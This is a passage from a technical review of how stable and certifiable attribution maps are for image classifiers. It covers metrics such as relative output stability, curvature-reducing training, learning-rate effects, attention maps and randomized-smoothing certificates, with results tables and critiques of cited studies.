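Their critique seems to have drawn few direct replies, and later work has often kept the older measure. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) scores maps by top-k intersection, Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses top-k overlap to compare maps from different models, and repeats the analysis for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) instead proposes comparing maps for inputs that the model itself treats as similar, because adversarial attacks make the result depend on how robust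 the model's predictions are.

### Stability relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues use a measure that takes the model's response into account. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) introduced it as relative output stability (ROS), together with relative input stability and a version based on the network's internal activations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still lists all three among the existing measures. If z(x) is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, then

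ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x′) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖ ÷ max(‖z(x′) − z(x)‖, c).

Apart from using the change in class scores, the metric works like RIS, and lower values are again better. A high value means that the map changed a lot although the output hardly changed.

Adversarial training can worsen ROS even when it makes the map more stable. Suppose a perturbation changes the map of an ordinary network by 40% and its class scores by 2, so the ratio is 0.2. If adversarial training reduces the change in the map to 20% and the change in the class scores to 0.5, the ratio rises to 0.4, which is worse, even though the map changes half as much. ROS also depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying them all by 10 divides ROS by 10 but leaves the relative change in the map the same.

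### Adversarial training with a filter on the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a smoothing filter inside the network. The one-layer curvature bound motivated the filter, which is meant to make the gradient vary more smoothly. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, A, each a grid of activations. The smoothing block blurs every feature map with a fixed 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, G, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, M, and adds the result to the original:

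output = A + M(G(A)).

The original maps also pass through, so the network can still use fine detail. The block follows the first convolutional or residual block and adds little computation. Most of the computation comes from the adversarial search, which took 40 steps per update on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each update therefore took 41 or 21 gradient evaluations per training image instead of one.

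The table shows accuracy on unperturbed images, the sparsity of gradient maps, and ROS. Sparsity is the Gini coefficient of the scores, so a higher value means a sparser map.

| Measure and dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
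| Sparsity, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ROS of gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| ROS of gradient, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROS of gradient, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ROS of IG, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| ROS of IG, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ROS of IG, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

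In every case, adversarial training made the maps sparser and worsened their ROS. The filter kept nearly all of the sparsity and recovered part of the loss in ROS. The share recovered ranged from almost four fifths for gradients on ImageNette to almost nothing for gradients on CIFAR-10.

Bhusal and colleagues compared attribution maps before and after adding Gaussian noise to the input. They used structural similarity, which measures how well local patterns in two images match. Ordinary training gave the least stable maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the filter improved them further, especially on ImageNette.

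On ImageNette, adversarial training with the filter raised the error rate about ninefold, from 3.7% to 33.4%. It also raised accuracy under attack from 1.6% to 13.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The training settings may be partly responsible for these poor results. Each search step was twice as large as the permitted change, so every step pushed each pixel to one end of its allowed range, and the search could not settle on a value in between.

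The evidence for the filter's effect on ROS is also weak. Bhusal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a filter that takes a plain average of each 3 × 3 block. By their formula, the Gaussian's standard deviation is at least 4.5 pixels, so its weights within a 3 × 3 block are almost equal and the two filters are nearly the same. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, the ROS of IG was 8.56 with the Gaussian, 10.18 with the plain average and 9.19 with no filter (lower is better). The difference between the two filters probably reflects variation between training runs, and it is larger than the improvement that the Gaussian appeared to bring.

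The filter's effect also depends on where it is placed. On CIFAR-10, putting it after the second or third block gave gradient maps a slightly worse ROS than adversarial training alone.

Faithfulness held up fairly well on the ROAD deletion test, where higher scores are better. With the filter, the score for gradient maps on ImageNette rose from 0.13 to 0.19. For IG, it fell from 0.40 to 0.38 on ImageNette and from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers computed these map scores on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. On ImageNette, this excludes the many images that only the ordinary network classified correctly.

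### The 65-person study

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students saw maps from all three networks for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the explanation was sufficient to understand the decision and, separately, that it made them trust the classification.

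| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with filter | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. The filter raised the sufficiency rating by 0.34 but the trust rating by only 0.06.

The students' trust ratings do not measure faithfulness, because the students could judge whether a map looked sensible for the picture but not whether it showed what the network had used. They gave the lowest ratings to maps from the ordinary network, which was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two networks on both datasets. The study did not include ImageNette, where the loss of accuracy was largest.

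## Lowering the curvature of the trained model

Training a network to have low input curvature avoids the computationally intensive search for a bad perturbation in every update. Researchers have lowered curvature with smoother activation functions and penalties in the training loss. A preprint from May 2026 suggests that a larger learning rate can be enough to lower it.

### The geometric argument

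Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the attribution map will look like. Given a target map t, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f stands for all the class outputs and γ sets how strictly they must stay the same. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat photograph. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, including plain gradients and IG, with 100 ImageNet photographs per method. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

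An attack that keeps f(x) constant has to move the input along a level surface of f, the set of all inputs with the same output. With two features, this surface is a contour line. The gradient is always at right angles to the surface, so the direction of the gradient map can change only as fast as the surface bends.

For f = x₁² + x₂², the level surfaces are circles around the origin. Moving a distance of 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same movement turns it by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, so the gradient turns by an angle equal to the curvature times the distance.

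In n dimensions, a level surface bends by different amounts in different directions. Let λ be its largest curvature near x, and let m(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ be the gradient map scaled to length 1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖m(x′) − m(x)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the length of the shortest route from x to x′ along the surface. That route can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, which weakens the bound. The theorem also requires the two outputs to be exactly equal.

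A follow-up, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removes both restrictions by using the whole Hessian. If its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds M, then

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ M × ‖x′ − x‖.

The two bounds are closely related because the curvature of a level surface is the second derivative of f along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. A map's direction is therefore easy to change where the Hessian is large or the gradient is small.

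In a ReLU network, the level surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds off these edges. For softplus networks, the 2019 paper shows that |λ| is at most βC, where C depends on the weights and on the smallest gradient length nearby. If C stays the same, halving β halves the bound.

### One softplus pass in place of many noisy ones

For a single layer, computing the gradient with softplus gives the same result as averaging ReLU gradients over noise. Take f(z) = max(0, z) and a random shift ε. The gradient at z − ε is 1 if ε is below z and 0 if it is above, so the average gradient is the probability that ε < z. The gradient of softplus, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)). This is exactly the probability that ε < z if ε follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and close to a Gaussian. Therefore

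E[f′(z − ε)] = P(ε < z) = 1/(1 + exp(−βz)) = softplus′(z).

The result extends to f(x) = max(0, w·x), because the noise affects the gradient only through w·ε and the gradient always points along w. If the noise along w is logistic with parameter β, then w·ε is ‖w‖ times as spread out, and the matching softplus has parameter β/‖w‖. Dombrowski and colleagues state the theorem for independent logistic noise in each feature, which makes w·ε a weighted sum of logistic variables. Such a sum is generally not logistic, so the equality is only approximate unless w has a single non-zero entry.

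SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise, for which softplus matches the noise-averaged ReLU closely but not exactly. With σ = 1.74/β, the two functions have the same output at the kink, and their gradients never differ by more than about 0.014. In the earlier example of max(0, x) with σ = 0.2, this gives β ≈ 8.7. Softplus then has gradients of 0.48 at −0.01 and 0.52 at 0.01, the same as the Gaussian average to two decimal places. It takes one gradient evaluation and has no sampling error, whereas SmoothGrad with 50 samples had a standard error of 0.07.

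Dombrowski and colleagues proposed using the original ReLU network for the prediction and computing the explanation map from a copy with the same weights but softplus activations. They found that a β of about 1 works well. When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, this method and SmoothGrad with 10 noisy copies of the input were about equally robust, and both were much more robust than the unsmoothed methods.

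The equivalence does not carry over exactly to deep networks. SmoothGrad adds noise once, at the input, while a softplus network smooths again at every layer. For example, applying ReLU n times in a row has the same effect as applying it once, so SmoothGrad's expected gradient at zero is ½ however many layers there are. Applying softplus n times gives

ln(n + exp(βx))/β,

whose gradient at zero is 1/(n + 1). With two layers it is ⅓, and with 50 it is about 0.02. The output drifts too. At zero it is ln(n + 1)/β, or 3.9 for 50 layers and β = 1, where the ReLU network returns 0. Different units also need different values of β to match the same input noise, because the right value depends on the length of their weight vectors. Dombrowski and colleagues claim the equivalence only for one layer, though they found that the two methods gave visually similar maps on deeper networks.

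### Curvature penalties and low-curvature networks

In the 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues changed the training instead. They added the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian to the loss. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so they estimated it with a random vector v of independent standard normal values:

E[‖∇²f(x) v‖²] = ‖∇²f(x)‖².

For example, if the Hessian has a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its product with v is (av₁, bv₂), and the expected squared length of this product is a² + b². One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second, through v·∇f(x), gives the product. Training then requires differentiating the result with respect to the weights.

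The penalty has no effect on a ReLU network, whose second derivatives are zero away from the kinks. The researchers therefore combined it with softplus and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. On CIFAR-10, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. The combination raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for IG. This test used random noise, so it did not measure resistance to the deliberate manipulation that motivated the work.

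Training can also reduce a Hessian penalty just by making all gradients smaller. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by dividing the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. To a first approximation, the relative change in the gradient under a small perturbation δ is at most this normalised curvature times ‖δ‖.

They limited the curvature of each layer instead of measuring it on training images. Their networks use softplus minus ln(2)/β, which returns zero at zero and so stops the drift. Training learns β and penalises large values of it, while other constraints limit how much the linear layers can stretch their inputs. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, were:

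| Training | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 271 | 77.4% | 100 s |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 s |
| Low-curvature network | 70 | 77.3% | 160 s |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2% | 270 s |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 350 s |
| Hessian penalty | 116 | 76.5% | 500 s |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 500 s |

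Softplus with weight decay lowered curvature as much as the specialised architecture, without slowing training. Training with the Hessian penalty, estimated here from differences between gradients, took five times as long as ordinary training and lowered curvature the least. Under random noise, the gradients of the low-curvature network with a gradient penalty changed about a tenth as much as those of the ordinary network.

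### The 2026 comparison

In their May 2026 preprint, Mehrpanah and colleagues compared ordinary training with six ways of lowering curvature. Their sensitivity score is again the distance between the scaled maps, and lower is better. The attack took 10 steps and could change the image by a vector of length 1, about 0.3% of the length of a typical input.

The table gives results for plain gradient maps of a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, averaged over 500 images. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to minimise the highest loss within a small distance of its current weights.

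| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity to attack | Sensitivity to random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

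The large learning rate reduced the average angle by which an attack rotated the attribution map from about 35 degrees to 6, without adding any computation per update. The explicit penalty did about as well, but training took about four times as long. With the large learning rate, some maps still changed a lot, and the standard deviation across images was 0.24 radians (about 14 degrees), more than twice the mean.

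Mehrpanah and colleagues call the penalty explicit curvature regularization, but it applies to the squared length of the input gradient, not to the Hessian. It can still lower curvature because their maps explain the logarithm of the predicted probability. With two classes, let p be the probability of the predicted class and z its log-odds. Then

∇ log p = (1 − p) ∇z and ∇² log p = (1 − p) ∇²z − p(1 − p) ∇z ∇zᵀ.

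The last term contains only first derivatives, so smaller gradients make it smaller.

The experiment is a weak test of adversarial training because it used a single search step and a perturbation limit of only 0.0001. Bhusal and colleagues, by comparison, used up to 40 steps.

The last column of the table suggests that the attack may not find the worst perturbations. The worst perturbation cannot change a map less than a random one of the same size, yet four of the seven networks have a higher score for random perturbations. Either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed the worst case. Like Chen and colleagues' search, the attack has no information about nearby kinks in a ReLU network, so it could easily miss perturbations that cross them. The large learning rate improves on ordinary training by a factor of 1.5 under random perturbations, compared with 6 under the attack.

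### Reading the 10% row

The drift described above is a likely reason why the network guesses at random when softplus replaces ReLU after training. The softplus used β = 1, and each layer's weights had adapted to inputs from ReLU units. Replacing the activations in 50 layers at once gives every layer inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Using the softplus copy only for explanations, as Dombrowski and colleagues proposed, would leave the deployed model's accuracy at 77%, but the maps would then describe a copy that cannot classify the images. Measuring the copy's accuracy before using its maps would reveal this and takes only forward passes. A larger β would keep the copy closer to the original but increase the copy's curvature.

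Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against relying on a sensitivity score alone, and rank the methods by adding up their ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, computation and the number of settings to tune. This ranking still places the swapped network above ordinary training, because its first places for sensitivity outweigh its last places for accuracy. Requiring a minimum accuracy would be a better safeguard than adding up ranks. The ranking also leaves out deletion and insertion tests.

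### Why a larger learning rate can lower curvature

Consider a single weight θ with the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weight. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces θ by

θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh) θ.

The weight moves towards the minimum only if ηh is below 2, so training cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η. For the ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for ordinary training, which gives a limit of 400, and a large learning rate of 0.5, which gives a limit of 4. Training close to this limit is said to be at the edge of stability.

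This limits the curvature with respect to the weights, but attribution maps depend on derivatives with respect to the input. The first layer of a network connects the two. Let W be its weight matrix, and let g be the gradient of the output f with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, which has length ‖g‖‖x‖. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg, which has length at most ‖W‖‖g‖. Therefore

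‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖∇_W f‖.

An output that responds weakly to the first layer's weights also responds weakly to the input, unless those weights are large. Similar inequalities hold for the later layers, and adding them up gives

c(x) × ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖²,

where θ now stands for all the weights and c(x) depends on the size of the weights and activations. Near a minimum, the curvature of the loss depends mainly on such squared gradients. The limit of 2/η on curvature in the weights therefore becomes a limit of roughly 2/(ηc) on curvature in the input.

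The argument assumes that training has nearly converged at a constant learning rate, that the loss has second derivatives, and that c does not fall as the learning rate rises. In a test on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, c rose with the learning rate, which is consistent with the last assumption. On the same network, the maps became less sensitive well before training converged. In the main experiments, the learning rate decayed slowly and training stopped once the loss reached a set threshold.

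Even under these assumptions, the argument shows only that the upper limit on curvature falls. A network trained at a low learning rate could have a curvature far below its limit. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that the gap between the curvature and its limit shrinks as the learning rate rises, but this weakens their case, because a smaller gap means a higher curvature for the same limit.

The argument also leaves out the kinks of a ReLU network, which are in the ∇²z term of the two-class formula for ∇² log p. It drops this term because p is close to 1 for a trained network, and keeps only the term with ∇z∇zᵀ. But the factor 1 − p multiplies both terms, so confidence shrinks them equally and doesn't justify dropping only one. The remaining term changes only the length of the two-class gradient, (1 − p)∇z, while the sensitivity score measures its direction. With ten classes, this term can also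 change the map's direction by changing the mixture of class gradients. The case for a large learning rate is therefore mainly experimental.

In those experiments, the low learning rate of 0.005 may have made ordinary training look more fragile than it usually is. Raising the rate improved accuracy by six percentage points, so a practitioner tuning it for accuracy alone would probably have chosen a higher one. Srinivas and colleagues started their ResNet-18 at 0.1. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the rate low for the other methods because several of them diverge at higher rates. It is unclear how well those methods would do at intermediate rates.

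Finding a suitable rate can also take several training runs, since the effect is strongest just below the rate at which training diverges.

### Smaller datasets and vision transformers

The ranking of the methods changes on other datasets. The table shows how sensitive plain gradient maps are to attack for three ResNets. STL10 is a ten-class dataset of 96 × 96 images with little training data.

| Training | Imagenette, ResNet-50 | STL10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
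|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Softplus from the start | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

On CIFAR-10, the explicit penalty made the maps more sensitive than ordinary training did, and adversarial training did better than the large learning rate. For IG maps on that dataset, the large learning rate was slightly worse than ordinary training (0.14 against 0.11). Among the networks trained with a countermeasure, those that used softplus from the start had the most consistent results. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained every network from scratch and left tests on the full ImageNet and on pretrained transformers to future work.

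The gains were much smaller on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained on Imagenette:

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with ReLU | 67% | 0.11 |
| GELU swapped in after training | 59% | 0.06 |
| GELU from the start | 63% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 73% | 0.07 |

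A reduction from 0.11 to 0.07 means that the attack turns the map by about 4 degrees instead of 6. Vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth activation function. The researchers replaced it with ReLU in all but two rows to isolate its effect. The standard design with GELU already scores 0.07, so the large learning rate improved on its accuracy but not its robustness.

A single large learning rate made the transformer's training unstable, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final classification layer, compared with 0.001 in ordinary training. Their theory covers plain stochastic gradient descent but not adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are common in transformer training.

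### Maps built from attention weights

Many users of transformers plot the attention weights instead of a gradient map. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and each layer computes how much every patch should use information from every other patch. A softmax makes these weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. To make a map, users can take the last layer's weights, average the weights over the layers, or trace them back through all the layers to the input, as attention rollout and attention flow do.

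An attack can move such a map further when the weights can become more concentrated. With two patches, shifting all the weight from one to the other moves the map from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If each weight has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible distance is 0.28, and if the weights are always equal, it is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove more generally that raising the minimum entropy of a layer's attention weights lowers the limit on how far an attack can move them.

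A large learning rate tends to increase the size of the weights from which the network computes attention. Larger weights concentrate the attention on fewer patches, which lets an attack change it more. On Imagenette, a large learning rate lowered the average entropy of the attention from 5.26 to 5.03 (completely even attention has an entropy of 5.27) and made three of the five kinds of attention map much more sensitive.

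To test whether the softmax was responsible, the researchers replaced softmax attention with kernelized attention, which applies GELU to the query and key vectors and multiplies the results without scaling the products to add up to 1.

| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary | Softmax, large rate | Kernelized, ordinary | Kernelized, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
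| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With kernelized attention, the large learning rate made three of the five maps less sensitive than in an ordinary kernelized network. But that network mostly has worse scores than the ordinary softmax network, and even with the large learning rate, kernelized attention beats the softmax network only on flow. The improvement appeared only with GELU, not with the four other activation functions the researchers tried, including ReLU and softplus, and they do not know why. Changing the attention mechanism also prevents users from reusing pretrained weights.

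Adversarial training gave the lowest sensitivity on four of the five softmax maps, but its maps had an average entropy of 5.27, the value for attention spread evenly across patches. Their sensitivity is low because they barely distinguish one patch from another.

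## Proving that an attribution map is stable (randomized smoothing)

A measured stability score covers only the perturbations tested. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image can go up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2^150,528 possible perturbations, and an evaluator typically tries about 50. An attack searches more efficiently but can still miss the worst case. A small measured change can therefore mean that the map is stable or that the search was poor. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes a stated result.

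Most certificates for attribution maps use randomized smoothing. As in SmoothGrad, the user adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes an attribution map for each, and combines the maps by a vote or an average. The stronger the noise, the more slowly the combined map can change as the input changes, for any network.

### From noisy maps to certified pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel of a map separately. They adapt a method that Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, developed for segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. An attribution map becomes a segmentation with two classes, important and unimportant. The procedure is:

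1. Make n copies of the image, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and compute an attribution map for every copy.
2. In each map, mark the highest-scored K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, count the maps that vote for each label.
4. Test whether the winning label would get more than a share τ of the votes if the number of copies were unlimited.
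5. Give the pixel its winning label if it passes the test, and leave it undecided otherwise.

For every pixel that passes, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. Anani and colleagues use 100 copies, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674, the radius is 0.10.

The formula comes from the worst-case arrangement of the votes. Suppose that the images whose maps mark a pixel as important are separated from the rest by a flat boundary, and that the original image is one of them, at distance t from the boundary. The share of noisy copies whose maps mark the pixel is then Φ(t/σ). A perturbation that moves the image straight to the boundary reduces this share to one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other arrangement with the same starting share lets it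 fall to one half over a shorter distance. A share above 0.75 therefore guarantees a distance of at least 0.674σ.

### Testing 50,176 votes at once

The test in step 4 is necessary because 100 votes only estimate the true share. If the true share is exactly 0.75, a pixel has a 0.04% chance of getting 89 or more votes out of 100, so 89 votes would be enough for one pixel with a permitted error of 0.1%. But a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and at that error rate up to 50 of them could pass by luck.

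Fischer and colleagues therefore limit the chance that even one pixel in the whole image passes wrongly. The simplest way to do this is to divide the permitted error by the number of pixels, which leaves about 0.000002% per pixel and raises the required votes to 96 out of 100. The radius still comes from the 0.75 threshold, so with only 100 copies, a pixel needs much more agreement between the maps than the radius reflects. With 1,000 copies, about 82% of the votes would be enough.

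The same arithmetic explains why the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method when Anani and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95. A pixel with a true share of 0.95 has a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 votes, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote fails the test. With the simple correction, a pixel would need at least 346 votes, all in agreement, to pass.

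The procedure must also use separate votes to choose a label and to test it, because the winner of a small sample tends to look stronger than it is. Fischer and colleagues guess the winning label from one set of noisy copies and test it on another.

### How large the radius is

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 0.17, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation for pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, changes each value by 0.17/388 ≈ 0.00043. That is about a tenth of one grey level on the usual 0 to 255 scale, too small to represent in an image file that stores whole grey levels.

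A perturbation can also change only part of the image. The same radius allows a change of about 1.5 grey levels in every colour value of a 16 × 16 patch, or of 43 grey levels in a single value. The certificate is therefore more useful against small local changes than against faint changes to the whole image.

The perturbation in the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues can have a length of 12.2, about 72 times the certified radius. Certifying a map against it with the same threshold would require noise with a standard deviation of 18, which would destroy the image because pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

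### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the vote among noisy maps, not to the map of the original image. The noisy copies almost never coincide with the original, so replacing the original's map with any other would leave the label and radius of every certified pixel unchanged. A user who wants the guarantee must therefore show the reader the smoothed map, which is also subject to the smooth-surrogate objection to SmoothGrad.

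The proof shows that a certified pixel's label keeps more than half of the votes at every perturbed input within the radius, but not that its share stays above τ. If 76% of the noisy maps mark a pixel as important, a tiny perturbation can lower the share to 74% and make the pixel undecided, but it cannot switch the pixel to the opposite label within the radius. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one Fischer and colleagues state, which is that the pixel keeps its label throughout the radius. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats their claim.

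An undecided pixel may still be stable. With σ = 0.15, the noise vector used for the vote has a length of about 58, or 575 times the guarantee's radius of 0.10. A pixel can fail the vote under this much noise and still keep the same majority label under every perturbation of length 0.10.

### Twelve attribution methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues certified maps from 12 attribution methods on four convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using 100 ImageNet pictures. They chose pictures that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may be worse on ambiguous ones. For each method, they computed maps at the input pixels and at the network's final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse maps from that layer to the size of the picture.

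RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the best balance of robustness, localization and faithfulness. RISE covers the picture with random masks, records the output for each mask, and averages the masks weighted by these outputs. LRP passes the output backwards through the layers by fixed rules. Anani and colleagues did not test LRP on the transformer, so only the result for RISE is based on all five networks.

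At the input pixels, RISE certified the largest share of pixels, followed by LRP. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients), IG and input times gradient certified almost none. Anani and colleagues attribute this to multiplication by the input, but that cannot explain the result for plain gradients, which don't use it. A more likely cause is that noise of this size moves the input across many kinks in the network's function, which reorders the scores. All the methods did better at the final layer, where the maps are coarser.

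**Localization.** On 2 × 2 grids of pictures, the researchers measured what share of the certified important pixels lay in the picture of the class being explained. With K = 10%, RISE, LRP and occlusion (which slides a blank square over the picture) scored nearly perfectly at the input. Scores are higher at low K partly because the correct picture fills only a quarter of the grid. With K = 50%, half the grid is important in every noisy map, so even a perfect map with no undecided pixels would score only about 0.5.

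**Faithfulness.** On a ResNet-18, deleting the certified important pixels at the input lowered the network's confidence fastest for RISE and LRP and slowest for Grad-CAM, which weights the network's feature maps by their gradients. At the final layer, deleting just the first group of pixels changed the prediction for most methods.

A high share of certified pixels does not show that an explanation is good. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced almost the same grid pattern for every picture. They were among the most robust methods at that layer but located the right picture no better than chance. They still did well on the deletion test, probably because deleting a regular grid of pixels disrupts the network regardless of where the relevant object is.

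The choice of K can also inflate the share of certified pixels. With K = 10%, a map of random noise marks each pixel as unimportant in 90% of the copies, which is above the 0.75 threshold. With 100 copies, only about 2% of the pixels would get the 96 votes needed to be certified as unimportant, but with 1,000 copies nearly all would be. The share of pixels certified as important is therefore more informative than the total certified share.

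### The cost of a certified map

Certification requires computing a separate map for each noisy copy of the input, so compute grows in proportion to the number of copies. The table uses the settings from Anani and colleagues, with 50 steps assumed for IG.

| Method | Passes for one map | Passes for a certified map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or LRP | 1 forward and backward | 100 forward and backward |
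| IG, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward | 5,000 forward and backward |
| Occlusion | about 730 forward | about 73,000 forward |
| RISE, 6,000 masks | 6,000 forward | 600,000 forward |

If a forward pass alone takes half the computation of a gradient evaluation, a certified RISE map takes the same computation as 300,000 gradient evaluations, or 3,000 times as much as a certified LRP map. LRP is therefore the better choice on convolutional networks unless the remaining difference in robustness matters a great deal. The user can reuse the noisy maps for every value of K and τ, but a new noise level requires new maps.

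Anani and colleagues give no running times. They cite the computation needed for sampling as the reason for testing only 100 pictures.

### Three guarantees with a different scope

Earlier certificates produced one number per image. According to Anani and colleagues, the first was a 2019 lower bound on top-k intersection for a version of SmoothGrad. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) instead bounds the cosine similarity between two maps. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) keeps the input fixed and guarantees that the prediction stays the same when the user adds features to an explanation. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the prediction stays the same after such additions.

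| Work | What changes | What the guarantee limits | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | The image, by a length of up to R | The majority label of each certified pixel | The smoothed map |
| Wang and Kong | The image, by a length of up to ε | The angle between the maps | The smoothed map |
| Xue and colleagues | Any r features join the explanation | The predicted class | A smoothed classifier |
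| Jin and colleagues | Up to r random features join the explanation | How often the predicted class changes | Any classifier, smoothed or not |

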